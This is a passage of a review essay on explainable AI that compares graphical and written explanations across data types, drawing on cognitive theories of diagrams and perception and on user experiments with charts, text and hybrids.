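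Hiding part of the input is also harder with time series than with photographs. A black patch can usually represent missing information in an image, but a heart rate of zero means something different from a missing measurement. Schlegel points out that such neutral values are not easy to define for time series. Techniques that hide parts of the input to see what changes can therefore produce misleading scores.

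Marked stretches can still help specialists who read the raw signal in their work. The healthcare review quotes a study of a system that identifies sleep stages from recordings of brain activity. Participants in the study felt confident about continuing when the regions the system had marked matched those they considered important.

Many systems avoid the problem by converting the signal into a table before it reaches the model. A day of wristband measurements can become three columns for steps, average heart rate and hours of sleep, and SHAP can then produce an ordinary bar chart. Of the 12 time-series studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, only four used time series alone, while the other eight also count as table studies because they used raw health records.

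*Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics* (Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 health studies from 2018 to 2022 that used data from wearable devices, sensors or phones. Sixteen studies gave explanations mainly as graphics, four as text alone, three as both and one as rules. These counts add up to 24, but the review's discussion gives 17 for graphics, which would bring the total to 25. SHAP appeared in 12 of the studies.

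The graphics were mostly familiar chart types. A study on detecting COVID-19 ranked its variables in a bar chart, and another study showed glucose levels in a bubble plot. Some designers used images that users already knew. One system for people with diabetes used rings like those on the Apple Watch, and a nearly closed ring warned of low blood glucose.

The written explanations included summaries of trends. One method uses protoforms, which are sentence templates with gaps, such as "On [most] days this week, your [step count] was [below your goal]." The program tries different ways to fill the gaps and keeps those that the data support. Such a summary can describe the week accurately without explaining any model. Abdelaal and colleagues include such summaries because they help people understand their own data, which is a broader meaning of "explanation" than most of the other reviews use.

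Another study compared two wordings for explaining how a fitness tracker had calculated a step goal. A system for people with high blood pressure emailed them a report that combined written advice with bar charts and line charts.

### Video and mixed data

Explanations of video usually adapt those for images. An interface can lay a heatmap over each frame to show where the evidence is, or pick out the few frames that mattered most to show when it occurs. Users may have to replay the clip if the heatmap flickers or the important movement lasts several seconds. A still frame will not capture that movement.

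These reviews include too few video studies to rank the forms reliably. The healthcare review's tables list eight, four in cancer radiology and four in physiotherapy. Three of the radiology studies traced predictions backward through a neural network, which is how heatmaps are usually made. Three of the physiotherapy studies instead described the patient's movements with measurements that people can name, so that therapists could give the system feedback on individual features. The angle of an elbow would be one such measurement. A designer can explain a video described this way like a table, with bars or sentences.

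Systems that combine data types, such as scans with doctors' notes, are still explained mostly through visual or quantitative techniques. Metta, Monreale and Rinzivillo (2026), in *A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 155 publications from 2018 to 2025 and found such techniques in 88.4 percent of them. That figure describes techniques rather than how explanations are delivered, and a quantitative technique may still reach the user as text. Because 48 percent of the publications concerned healthcare, the result may also reflect common practice in that field.

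### Why heatmaps outnumber bar charts

Heatmaps are more common than bar charts in the review by Cappuccio and colleagues, even though the review has more than twice as many labels for tables as for images.

One likely reason is that heatmaps can be used for several types of data, including photographs, paragraphs, recordings and tables. The reviewers assigned only 12 labels to saliency masks, the technique most closely tied to heatmaps, so many of the heatmaps probably came from other techniques. Explanations of tables are spread over many kinds of chart. Besides bar charts, the review lists scatter plots, histograms, tree diagrams and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of varying width. Bar charts could therefore rank below heatmaps even if tables accounted for more graphics overall.

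### Does the data type decide the form?

The pattern that Cappuccio and colleagues describe could arise even if the type of data had no effect. Applying the review's overall shares, 54 percent graphics and 36 percent text, to every data type gives the following numbers:

| Data type | Labels | Expected graphics | Expected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 61 | 33 | 22 |
| Images | 26 | 14 | 9 |
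| Text | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| Time series | 13 | 7 | 5 |

Even if the form of explanation did not depend on the type of data, graphics would have the clearest lead for tables and images in a chart of raw counts, because the sample contains more of them. Graphics would lead by about 11 cases for tables and five for images, and by less for text data and time series. Text explanations would also look common for tables, with 22 cases. A real effect would have to show up in the percentages within each data type.

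Technique is also closely tied to data type. The reference lists in the review of 82 healthcare studies include 23 papers under SHAP, although the text of the review gives 17. Of the 23, 20 used tabular data. Another 15 papers used methods, such as Grad-CAM, that trace a prediction backward through a neural network. Ten of these used images and three used video.

Data type influences the form of an explanation partly by limiting which techniques can be used. Grad-CAM, for example, needs feature maps, which a model of loan applications normally doesn't have. But SHAP works on both images and tables, and its values for a table can be presented in a sentence or a chart, as in the loan example.

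The effect of the field of application is harder to separate from that of the data. Cappuccio and colleagues associate health with both tables and images, and finance with tables and time series. A high share of heatmaps in radiology could come from the use of images, the use of convolutional networks, or radiologists' habit of looking for abnormal regions. In the video studies, explanations differ between radiology and physiotherapy, which suggests that the field can change the explanation even when the type of raw data is the same.

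Users also differ between data types. Of the 82 healthcare studies, 75 mainly involved people with formal medical training. All four studies with text data are among the other seven. Any difference between text and images in this sample could therefore be a difference between lay people and doctors.

Researchers also disagree about which techniques suit which users. Cappuccio and colleagues report that designers tend to prefer SHAP for non-experts because its graphics are intuitive. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, which focuses on language models, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) consider SHAP and LIME best suited to developers and model auditors. They recommend counterfactuals for doctors, bankers, patients and customers. Since counterfactuals are easy to put into words, following this advice would probably lead to more text for lay users, whatever the data type. The advice is a design proposal,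 not an experimental result.

The wearable studies allow a rough test because their data are fairly similar. Only five of the 25 studies tested their explanations with users, who were all healthy volunteers or patients with raised blood pressure. Abdelaal and colleagues' descriptions suggest that all five used text, either alone or with graphics. Only seven of the 25 studies used any text. If the five had been chosen at random from the 25, the chance that all of them used text would be about one in 2,500.

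The difference is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, although 25 studies are a small sample and someone else might classify a few of them differently. Researchers may have chosen words because their users were not specialists, or people who care about wording may be more likely to run user studies. Either way, the form varied a great deal while the type of data stayed much the same.

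## Why graphics might help with tables and images

Designers often choose graphics to explain tables and images, although they could use other forms for the same data. Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that graphics "can make patterns and relationships more apparent" in both. They also think graphics are common because people find them intuitive. Both ideas are interpretations of the review's counts, and the reviewers did not test whether people see more in a chart of a loan decision than in a paragraph about it.

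Several older theories could support the suggestion that graphics might help with tables and images. They come from research on physics problems, statistical charts, business tables and classroom lessons, so applying them to AI explanations is an extrapolation.

### The same information at a different cost

A chart and a paragraph can contain the same SHAP values but take different amounts of work to understand. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if people can infer everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is just as quick and easy from the other.

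Working something out from a text or diagram consists of search (finding the relevant items), recognition (noticing that they fit a rule the reader knows) and inference (applying the rule). In a text, the items form a list, so each item is next to only the one before and the one after. In a diagram, several items can share a place, and each place can have many neighbours.

Larkin and Simon compared a written description with a diagram of a physics problem involving two weights, three pulleys and some ropes. Solving it takes seven inferences in either form, but a solver using the written version has to check 138 items along the way, assuming a simple search procedure. A solver using the diagram follows the ropes and never has more than two neighbouring places to check. The figure of 138 comes from this analysis, not from timing people.

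In a geometry problem, the diagram helped more with recognition. The written problem mentioned some crossing lines but not the angles and triangles they form, which appear as soon as someone draws the lines. Larkin and Simon's argument depends heavily on the assumption that people see such features at "essentially zero cost".

Ropes, triangles and the pixels of a photograph have real positions, but the columns of a loan table don't. Larkin and Simon also examine "artificial" diagrams, such as supply and demand curves. A reader can see from the points where the curves cross that a tax raises the price by less than the tax itself. A bar chart of SHAP values is artificial in the same way, because the designer invents a position for each number.

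Diagrams help only "sometimes", as Larkin and Simon put it in their title. They are largely useless to people who have not learned how to reason from them, which may be why physics professors complain that students refuse to draw any. A diagram also has to group the information that people will use together, and Larkin and Simon warn that there is no guarantee that it will.

### Finding the third of nine features

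Suppose the loan model had nine inputs, and a paragraph listed the size of each contribution in the order of the bank's table: income 0.05, account age 0.03, missed payments 0.12, loan size 0.08, debt ratio 0.22, years in job 0.02, savings 0.09, credit cards 0.04 and recent applications 0.06.

A reader can find the third most important input by keeping a ranked list of the three largest figures so far. The reader compares each new figure with the lowest on the list, and moves up the list as long as the new figure is larger.

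| Figure read | Comparisons | Shortlist afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.05, 0.03 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 |
| 0.22 | 3 | 0.22, 0.12, 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.22, 0.12, 0.08 |
| 0.09 | 2 | 0.22, 0.12, 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.22, 0.12, 0.09 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.22, 0.12, 0.09 |

Without a chart, finding the third most important feature, savings, takes nine readings and 14 comparisons, or 23 steps. The reader also has to remember three names and three numbers. In a bar chart sorted by importance, the reader finds the top bar, moves down twice and reads the label, which takes four steps and no comparisons.

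Most of this benefit comes from the sorting, however. If the writer had listed the inputs in order of importance, the reader would reach savings after three readings. An experiment that compared a sorted chart with an unsorted paragraph could therefore attribute the effect of sorting to graphics.

The chart keeps an advantage for questions that the sorted order does not answer. For example, finding the largest drop in importance from the sorted paragraph takes nine readings, eight subtractions and seven comparisons of the differences, or 24 steps. In the chart, the reader can see this drop, from debt ratio to missed payments, in the outline of the bars. Counting that as one step assumes that seeing takes almost no effort.

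The paragraph is better if the reader wants to know exactly how much savings contributed, because the reader can find the word "savings" and read the number next to it. With the chart, the reader has to follow the bar to its end, look across to the axis and estimate the value. Many designers avoid this by printing the numbers on the bars, so part of the explanation is then text.

### Bars, colours and the accuracy of the eye

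Step counts ignore mistakes. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked ten basic visual judgements by how accurately they expected people to make them:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along identical scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

The ranking draws partly on a law from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perceived ones:

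p = k × a^α

Here a is the actual size, p is the perceived size, and k and α are constants. The exponent α is close to 1 for length, lower for area and lower still for volume. If α were 0.7 for area, a patch four times as large as another would look only about 2.6 times as large.

Cleveland and McGill then tested part of the ranking in two experiments, each with 51 participants who gave usable answers. They showed people two marked bars or segments and asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Average errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as those for position. Errors for angles in pie charts were almost twice as large as those for position in bar charts. A follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, again found that people judged position most accurately, followed by length, then angle and slope, and finally area.

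These results are relevant when choosing between two common charts of SHAP values. Readers can compare two positive contributions in an ordinary bar chart by the positions of the bars' ends, but the bars in a waterfall chart float, so readers have to compare their lengths, which is less accurate.

A heatmap shows importance by colour, which is in the bottom group of Cleveland and McGill's ranking. Neither experiment tested colour or shading, so that rank depends on earlier research and their reasoning. They give the example of a map that shades each US state by its murder rate. Texas looks imposing and Rhode Island is hard to see, because a large state contains more ink than a small one with the same rate. LIME's heatmaps could mislead in the same way, since a large superpixel may look more important than a small one with a higher weight.

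The shaded map also made some neighbouring states look like distinct clusters, partly because of the choice of shades. A heatmap's colour scale could likewise exaggerate how sharply a patch's scores differ from those around it.

Cleveland and McGill proposed replacing the shading on a map of the United States with a small framed bar on each state. This works for a map, but thousands of bars would hide a photograph. Heatmaps show places but are less accurate about amounts, which is a sensible trade-off for many users.

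Cleveland and McGill also value graphs for revealing patterns, though they agree that tables would be better if the only goal were to convey exact numbers. They expect charts that people judge more accurately to reveal patterns better, but their two experiments measured only the accuracy of the judgements, not whether people found patterns.

### Matching the format to the question

According to Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit, the best format depends on the question. Spatial questions are about relationships, such as whether the predicted risk rises faster at high debt ratios. Symbolic questions are about particular values, such as the exact contribution of savings. Vessey argued that people answer spatial questions better with graphs and symbolic ones better with tables, because they don't have to translate between the format and the question.

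Text also suits exact values, but a paragraph has no rows and columns to guide the eye, so finding one number among thirty may take longer than in a table. Extending the theory from tables to written explanations is reasonable but needs to be tested separately.

In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) tested the theory on 128 business students. The students saw a year of deposits and withdrawals as a graph or a table (reproduced in *Decision making with visualizations*). On symbolic tasks, they did markedly better when the format matched the task. They preferred tables to graphs. Vessey and Galletta advise designers to study the tasks people face rather than satisfy each manager's wishes.

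The theory also extends to maps, which, like heatmaps, use position to convey information. In an experiment reported in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, people decided faster and more accurately with a map than with a table when the task depended on which areas were next to each other.

Research on graphs and tables gives little support to the idea that graphics are generally better. After a series of experiments, Dickson, DeSanctis and McBride concluded that such claims were "unsupported", at least for decisions, and that the effect of a format depended largely on the task. Meyer, in *A new look at an old study on information display*, reanalysed a large study from 1927 that had recommended different kinds of graph for different comparisons. Only the 1927 study's claim that tables are best for recalling specific values held up.

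The fit between format and task may also matter less than practical problems. Urbaczewski and Koivisto (2008), in *The Importance of Cognitive Fit in Mobile Information Systems*, repeated the 1991 experiment on a mobile device and got roughly the same results, but crowded screens and difficult text entry mattered much more than fit.

### Using pictures and words together

If graphics and words suit different questions, an interface that answers several questions may need both. Sevastjanova, Beck and colleagues (2018) argue this for machine learning models in *Going beyond Visualization*. Graphics can summarise a lot of information in a small space, while words can explain a particular rule, constraint or relationship in detail. For the loan model, a chart could show the contributions of all nine inputs, and a sentence could explain how the bank calculates the debt ratio.

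The simplest combination gives all the information as both graphics and text. This might serve people who prefer either form, and the repetition can help them remember the main message. However, explaining every decision a model makes in writing would overwhelm readers. Sevastjanova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the information between the two forms, for example by showing an overview as a graphic and displaying a written explanation of one case when the user points to it. They admit that deciding what to draw and what to write is subjective, and they argue for this design without testing it on users.

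*An experimental comparison of tabular and graphic data presentation* found that people who had both graphs and tables were slower but more accurate. If the same is true of AI explanations, showing both would suit a loan officer with ten minutes for each case better than a driver with two seconds.

The psychologist Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning suggests a reason to speak the words that accompany a graphic. In this theory, people take in pictures and spoken words through partly separate channels, each with limited capacity. People can keep looking at a chart while they listen to an explanation, whereas they have to look away to read a caption. Researchers call this advantage of speech over written text the modality effect.

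A voice could say "missed payments added 0.12" while the interface highlights the matching bar. The benefit should be greatest when the display moves on by itself. It tends to shrink when people set their own pace, because they can go back and forth between the caption and the chart. The theory is also about learning from lessons, whereas a user of an AI system may only want to check one decision.

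Designers can also use graphics instead of sound to reduce switching between chart and caption. Sevastjanova and colleagues describe word-sized graphics that fit into a line of text. For example, a tiny bar could follow the words "debt ratio."

### Why words are poor at showing location

A heatmap for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives each of the 50,176 pixels a colour. A literal written version would have a sentence for each pixel, such as "Row 113, column 87 has an importance of 0.42." At nine words per pixel, it would be about 450,000 words long and take about 30 hours to read.

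This comparison exaggerates how much information a heatmap contains. A typical Grad-CAM heatmap starts as a grid of seven by seven cells, so listing its values takes only 49 sentences. Someone could read them in about two minutes but still wouldn't see the shape of the important region. If the list goes row by row, the sentence for each cell comes seven sentences after the one for the cell directly above it. The reader would have to search the list for neighboring cells, as Larkin and Simon describe, and rebuild the picture in memory.

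A direction such as "upper left" is short but too vague. Even if it means one ninth of the picture, it covers about 5,600 pixels. Row and column numbers can define a box precisely, but readers would have to find it in the photograph. It would be easier if the interface drew the box.

Words work much better when the region has a name. "The dog's left ear" identifies a place in a few words, and doctors routinely describe places in the body this way. But the system must first work out that the patch covers an ear. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the patch covers the whole ear or just its tip, which a heatmap may show at a glance.

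However, a heatmap does not show which feature of a highlighted region mattered. Suppose the brightest patch in a photograph of a bird lies on its wing. The model may have responded to the colour of the feathers, their pattern, the outline of the wing or the leaves visible behind its edge. The difference matters because a model that relies on the leaves will probably fail on a photograph taken at sea, while one that relies on the feathers may not.

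Bar charts for tables have less of this problem because each bar is labeled with its column's name, so even a simple chart needs words to be understood.

A caption such as "striped wing" could fill the gap, as long as the stripes affected the output. But a caption from a separate program that only describes the bright patch will sound just as convincing when the model was using the leaves.

### Plots as the default

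Graphics might also be common because software makes them easy to produce. The Python library SHAP, for instance, has ready-made functions for bar charts, waterfall charts and beeswarm plots. A researcher who wants sentences has to either write a template, decide which inputs to leave out and check the wording, or use a language model and check what it writes. Convenience, rather than any benefit to readers, could therefore explain much of the lead that graphics have in the literature.

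The review by Cappuccio and colleagues contains some indirect support. They suggest that audio and tangible explanations may be rare partly because they cost more to develop, and that video is rare partly because it takes a long time to produce. If so, plots could be common partly because they are cheaper and quicker to make. They also cite several studies that found that most XAI work relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Researchers who read charts every day may find them more intuitive than users do.

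Testing the convenience explanation directly would require knowing which software was used to make each interface, which is not among the 13 properties that the review collected. Another test would be to compare the published graphics with the standard output of the explanation libraries. If most were unmodified, convenience would be a more likely explanation. The many interactive interfaces in the review are some evidence against it, since their designers must have done more than save a default plot.

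Convenience and usefulness can also go together. The developers of a library may have chosen bar charts because people read them well.

### Predictions for experiments

The theories differ enough to make different predictions:

| Account | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| Cost of search | Charts save more time with thirty inputs than with three, even if the text is in order of importance |
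| Accuracy of the eye | People compare amounts better with aligned bars than with colours |
| Cognitive fit | Graphics help with patterns, while tables or text help with exact values |
| Modality effect | Speech with a chart beats text with a chart if the display sets the pace |
| Location in images | Heatmaps help people say where the evidence is, but not what it is |
| Software defaults | No reliable advantage for graphics once the content is the same |

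The last prediction also requires assuming that graphics are popular only because they are convenient. The account explains why researchers use plots, but plots could be helpful as well as convenient. An experiment in which charts worked better than text would show that charts are useful, but not why they are common.

An overall tie between charts and text would be just as hard to interpret. If half the questions were spatial and half symbolic, the opposite effects that cognitive fit predicts could cancel out. Experimenters need to report the results separately for each kind of question. They also need to present the same numbers in the same order in both the text and the chart, or they will be testing content as well as form.

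Even when graphics help, it may be unclear why. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers quote a 1992 complaint that many studies had shown pictures helping people understand text, but nobody had a clear idea of the mental processes involved. They argue that the same is true of graphics in learning and problem-solving generally. Recording where people look, or how much longer they take as the number of inputs grows, would reveal more about these processes than a single score for understanding.

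These theories concern how easily and accurately people extract the information in an explanation, and none of them predicts whether people will notice that the AI system is wrong. A clear chart of a bad model's reasons could help users spot a suspicious input, but it could also make the advice look more credible. An experiment on decisions therefore has to include cases where the system is wrong and measure how often people follow its advice anyway.

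Changes in what researchers publish could test whether they favor graphics for convenience. Language models can now write the text, so written explanations should become more common if the effort of producing them was the obstacle. If graphics keep their lead for tables and images even when text takes no more effort than graphics, convenience will be a weaker explanation. The test is imperfect because language models may also have made the text better.

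## Experiments comparing charts and text for tabular data and recommendations

Charts are popular, but experiments on tables and recommendations do not show that users generally understand them better than text with the same content. In one experiment, lay users preferred graphics but understood text better. In another, people understood a diagram better but rated a text as more useful. Others showed no reliable difference.

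Part of the confusion comes from measures with similar names. In a test of understanding, participants answer questions that have right and wrong answers, such as what a system will do next or which input mattered most. Ratings measure how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation seemed to them. Someone who misreads a chart can still find it clear, so high ratings don't show that people understood the explanation.

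### When people understood text better

Some of the early evidence came from recommender systems, which suggest films, books or songs. Kouki, Getoor and colleagues (2017) surveyed people online about explanations in various text and graph-based formats. They called their recommender "hybrid" because it combined several sources of information, not because its explanations combined text and graphics. Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual or Textual* that people tended to prefer simple graphics to complex ones, and that in 2019 Kouki and colleagues found text more persuasive than graphics. More persuasive explanations aren't necessarily better, since they may also lead people to accept bad recommendations.

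In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021), Szymanski and colleagues studied which explanations users of a news application preferred and how well they performed with them. Lay users preferred graphics but performed significantly worse with them than with text. When the team combined the two, lay users understood the hybrid better than the graphics alone and did not find it harder to use.

However, the improvement could have come entirely from the text. Comparing a hybrid with a chart shows whether adding text helps, but finding out whether the chart adds anything requires comparing the hybrid with text alone.

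*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, a 2023 follow-up by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, attributes the preference for graphics that people misread to cognitive biases, possibly including confirmation bias. Lay users may take a complicated graphic as support for what they already believed, and like it for that reason.

Text also did better in an experiment with phone apps, and there people preferred it too. Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, asked 293 people, most of them students, to imagine using two apps. A weather app helped them decide whether to leave a delicate tree on the balcony overnight, and a sleep app advised them to get up half an hour earlier. Sixty-two people saw no explanation, 119 read a short text and 112 saw a graph.

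For the weather app, the text explanation gave the number of degrees by which the actual temperature could differ from the forecast. The graph showed this range as an area around the forecast temperature. Participants then chose which of four statements best described how the app worked. The text group chose correctly more often, felt they understood the app better and were more satisfied with the explanation. The two groups' ratings of the app as a whole did not differ significantly. Hein and colleagues had predicted that people would find graphs more satisfying.

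A likely reason is that readers had to interpret the graph themselves. Someone who has never seen a shaded band around a line has to guess that it means uncertainty. The test may also have favoured text, since the four answers were sentences and some participants had just read a similar sentence.

### A preference for diagrams, and a doubtful test

*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) also reports that people preferred graphics but understood text better. The evidence that they understood text better is weaker than it looks.

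Each of the 66 participants chose a favourite set of books and received one recommendation, explained in three ways. The first explanation was a sentence naming books from the chosen set that were similar to the recommended book. The second was a network diagram that showed each book as a dot, coloured by its characteristics, with lines between books that shared readers. The third was a SHAP chart.

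The network diagram came first in 29 of the 66 rankings, more often than either alternative. The SHAP chart came last more than 35 times. However, the text scored higher than the diagram on what the researchers call "objective understanding" (p = 0.046). If the two designs were equal on this measure, a difference at least this large would turn up in about one in 22 experiments.

Despite its name, this measure was a rating of agreement with three statements, not a test. One statement was that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to the participant's earlier choices. The text explanation gave almost exactly that reason, so agreement shows that people had read the sentence, but not that they understood the recommender. The designs also differed in content, since only the diagram showed which books had readers in common. A fairer test would use a question that participants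 could answer from any of the three designs, such as which book in their list had counted most.

### When a diagram worked better

The clearest result in favour of graphics comes from the experiment with the simulated car. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) reports results for 231 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw the same rules in one of four forms: the decision tree, a basic text generated from the tree, a tidier text with simpler wording and indentation, or the program.

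Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car driving, which ended at a finish line for some and in a crash for others. Everyone then watched four short clips, predicted what the car would do next in each and rated their confidence. They then made the same four predictions again with an explanation to refer to.

People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the tidier text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

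score = Σ (c × δ after the explanation) − Σ (c × δ before the explanation)

Here c is the confidence rating, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The sums run over the four questions. If someone is moderately confident (0.6) in a wrong answer, then very confident (0.8) in the right one after seeing the explanation, that question adds 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 to the score. The total can range from −8 to 8. The tree scored 2.5 points higher than the tidier text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the same text.

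People, however, rated the tidier text as more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any of the other three, even though it improved their predictions more than the tidier text did. The paper reports a significant lead for text over the tree on only one of the five rating scales, perceived usefulness. The form of the explanation had no significant effect on trust.

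The tree's success fits Larkin and Simon's account of search. A complete tree with three levels of tests has seven tests and eight outcomes, but predicting one action takes only three tests, and each answer leads the reader to the next test. With a paragraph, the reader first has to find the sentence that applies. This advantage may not extend to bar charts or shaded bands, which don't lead the reader to an answer this way. The tree also contains a lot of words, so it is as much a better layout for rules as it is a picture.

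The comparison may also have favoured the tree because the policy was originally a tree and the texts were translations of it. Someone describing the car's behaviour from scratch might have started with a general rule, such as "the car slows down behind other cars", and then added the exceptions.

### Text, graphics and both

A more even comparison comes from an experiment with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on those pointing to it. When the user enters a fact, the network recalculates the probabilities of the other variables. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, note that people have trouble following these calculations even though the model is supposed to be transparent.

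One network in the experiment concerned an invented skin disease. Learning that a patient had used a certain sunscreen raised the probability of the disease by 28 percentage points, which combined two opposing effects. Sunscreen use made it more likely that the patient had visited a beach that could cause the disease, which added 32 points, but the sunscreen also protected slightly against the disease, which subtracted four.

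The written explanation described each route in words such as "greatly increases" and "slightly reduces". The graphical explanation coloured the arrows by the size and direction of their effect, and used animation to trace one route at a time. A third group received both explanations and a fourth received neither. All four groups, including the one with only the written explanation, could see a plain diagram of the network.

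The 124 participants, about 30 per group, had passed a tutorial on a simpler network and earned 25 pence for each correct answer. Most had little or no experience with Bayesian networks. The odds ratios in the table compare each group's odds of a correct answer with those of the group without explanations. For example, if the group without explanations got half the answers right, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that the other group got four out of five right.

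| Question | Text | Graphics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does one fact matter? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How does one fact change the effect of another? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| By which routes does a fact have its effect? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

All the explanations helped with all three kinds of question. Text was somewhat ahead of graphics on the first two, but the two did not differ reliably on any of the three. Text and graphics together were better than graphics alone for judging how much one fact mattered. Nyberg and colleagues also state that the combination was better than text alone for questions about routes, but the p-value in their detailed results is 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is at most a hint of a benefit.

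Two features of the experiment worked against graphics. The questions were in words, and the written explanation often contained the exact phrase that answered them. The people who received graphics had also scored lower on a spatial reasoning test than the group without explanations, although adjusting for this did not change the conclusions. Graphics still nearly matched text, so they may be at least as good when answering a question doesn't depend on finding a phrase.

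No form of explanation helped reliably when people had to reason beyond what it stated. In one such question, participants had to say how the probability of the disease would change if the patient had also eaten an ice cream sold at the beach. The explanation covered how the sunscreen suggested a visit to the beach, but participants had to apply the same reasoning to the ice cream. There were only three questions of this kind, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

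### Satisfaction and trust without a test

Other recent comparisons collected ratings but did not test understanding. In one, by Ain and colleagues, graphical explanations received higher ratings than written ones. The system they studied recommends videos and articles to students, based on concepts the students have marked as not understood. The graphical version used coloured bands, coloured keywords, bar charts and a word cloud to show how closely each recommendation matched these concepts. The written version gave the same information in template sentences and percentages.

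Fifty-four people tried both graphical and text explanations. They rated their trust at 5.64 out of 7 with graphics and 5.28 with text, and their satisfaction at 4.21 and 4.01 out of 5. Their ratings of their own sense of control and of the system's transparency did not differ significantly. Forty-six people said they preferred graphics and six preferred text. But only 23 said that graphics gave them more trust in the system, while 18 saw no difference. One participant said that trust depends on how accurate the results are, not on how quickly an explanation can be understood.

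People may have preferred the graphics partly because they took less effort to use. The coloured bands were visible as soon as the recommendations appeared, but people using the written version had to press a button to see the similarity scores. Several participants praised the graphics for saving them such clicks. A written version that showed the two or three most important scores from the start might have done better.

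Ain and colleagues conclude that graphics led to more "appropriate trust", by which they mean relying on the system when it is right and recognising when it is wrong. Their questionnaire cannot establish this because they did not compare people's reactions to good and bad recommendations.

A much larger experiment found that no single presentation worked best. Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, asked 1,252 people in Canada about their sleep, friends, work and other aspects of daily life. A model used the answers to predict each person's well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. One group saw only the score, and another saw how it compared with the rest of the population. The other four groups each received an explanation based on the five most influential factors, in one of four formats: text, a list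 of numbers, a radar chart, or an interactive display that let people change their answers and see the effect on the score.

These are the increases in satisfaction over the group that saw only the score, on a five-point scale:

| Explanation | Increase |
|---|---|
| Radar chart | 0.92 |
| Interactive display | 0.91 |
| Text | 0.85 |
| Numbers | 0.78 |
| Comparison with the population | 0.22 |

The four explanations based on the model did not differ significantly. With more than 200 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a large difference. The figures are consistent with an advantage of at most about 0.2 points for the chart over text. The abstract reports the highest satisfaction for the chart and the interactive display and recommends using them, but the data don't support preferring them to text.

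The experiment also did not isolate the effect of graphics. The radar chart came with a short written summary. It plotted each person's values for the five factors, whereas the list of numbers showed how many points each factor had contributed to the score. The text explanation contained no numbers.

Satisfaction with the explanation also had no significant relationship with the accuracy of the model's predictions, which missed people's measured well-being by 12.6 points on average. Someone who understood why their score was badly wrong might be expected to report less satisfaction, so this result is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a substitute for understanding.

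In their 2023 study, Szymanski and colleagues tested an app that recommends exercises and lessons to people with chronic pain. The 262 participants first saw an explanation as either text or a graphic, then saw a hybrid of the two. They strongly preferred the hybrid, but only their ratings of usefulness changed, with little difference in trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. The hybrid always came second, so participants were already familiar with the task and half of the explanation. Adding text to the graphic helped more than adding the graphic to text, which fits the 2021 finding that lay users had trouble with graphics alone.

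### Technique may matter more than form

*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) examines how the explanation technique and its presentation each affect users. A 2025 article from the same project compared feature importance, rules and counterfactuals, each presented as graphics or text, in two fields. The technique mainly affected how well people understood the explanation, while the choice between graphics and text mainly affected their confidence.

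If this holds more widely, a bank that wants applicants to understand its decisions should choose between a list of contributions, a rule and a counterfactual before considering charts. It should also be wary of explanations that make people more confident without improving their understanding.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the effects of content and format in explanations of a tool that predicts cancer risk. They presented SHAP values as charts, and a simpler measure (how much the prediction changes when one input is removed) as both charts and text. Members of the public and people with some medical training rated the simpler measure easier to understand and more trustworthy. However, most of the evidence came from comparing its text version with the SHAP charts, so people may have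 been responding to the text more than to the measure. Tests of actual comprehension showed no clear difference.

### The meta-analysis and the two meanings of "text"

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues pooled the results of 44 studies from nine papers on explanations and human decisions. It found that explainable AI is more effective for text data than for tables, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decisions.

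In this finding, "text" refers to the type of data being explained. A study of film reviews counts as text even if the interface only shades words, while a study that explains loan decisions in written paragraphs counts as tabular because loan applications are tabular data. The finding therefore doesn't directly show whether a bank should use charts or sentences.

The result is also fragile because the 44 studies come from nine papers, and studies in the same paper usually share a task and a design. One unusual paper could account for much of the difference between text and tables. People might also benefit more from explanations of text because they can judge a film review for themselves, whereas few can tell from a row of financial figures whether a borrower will default.

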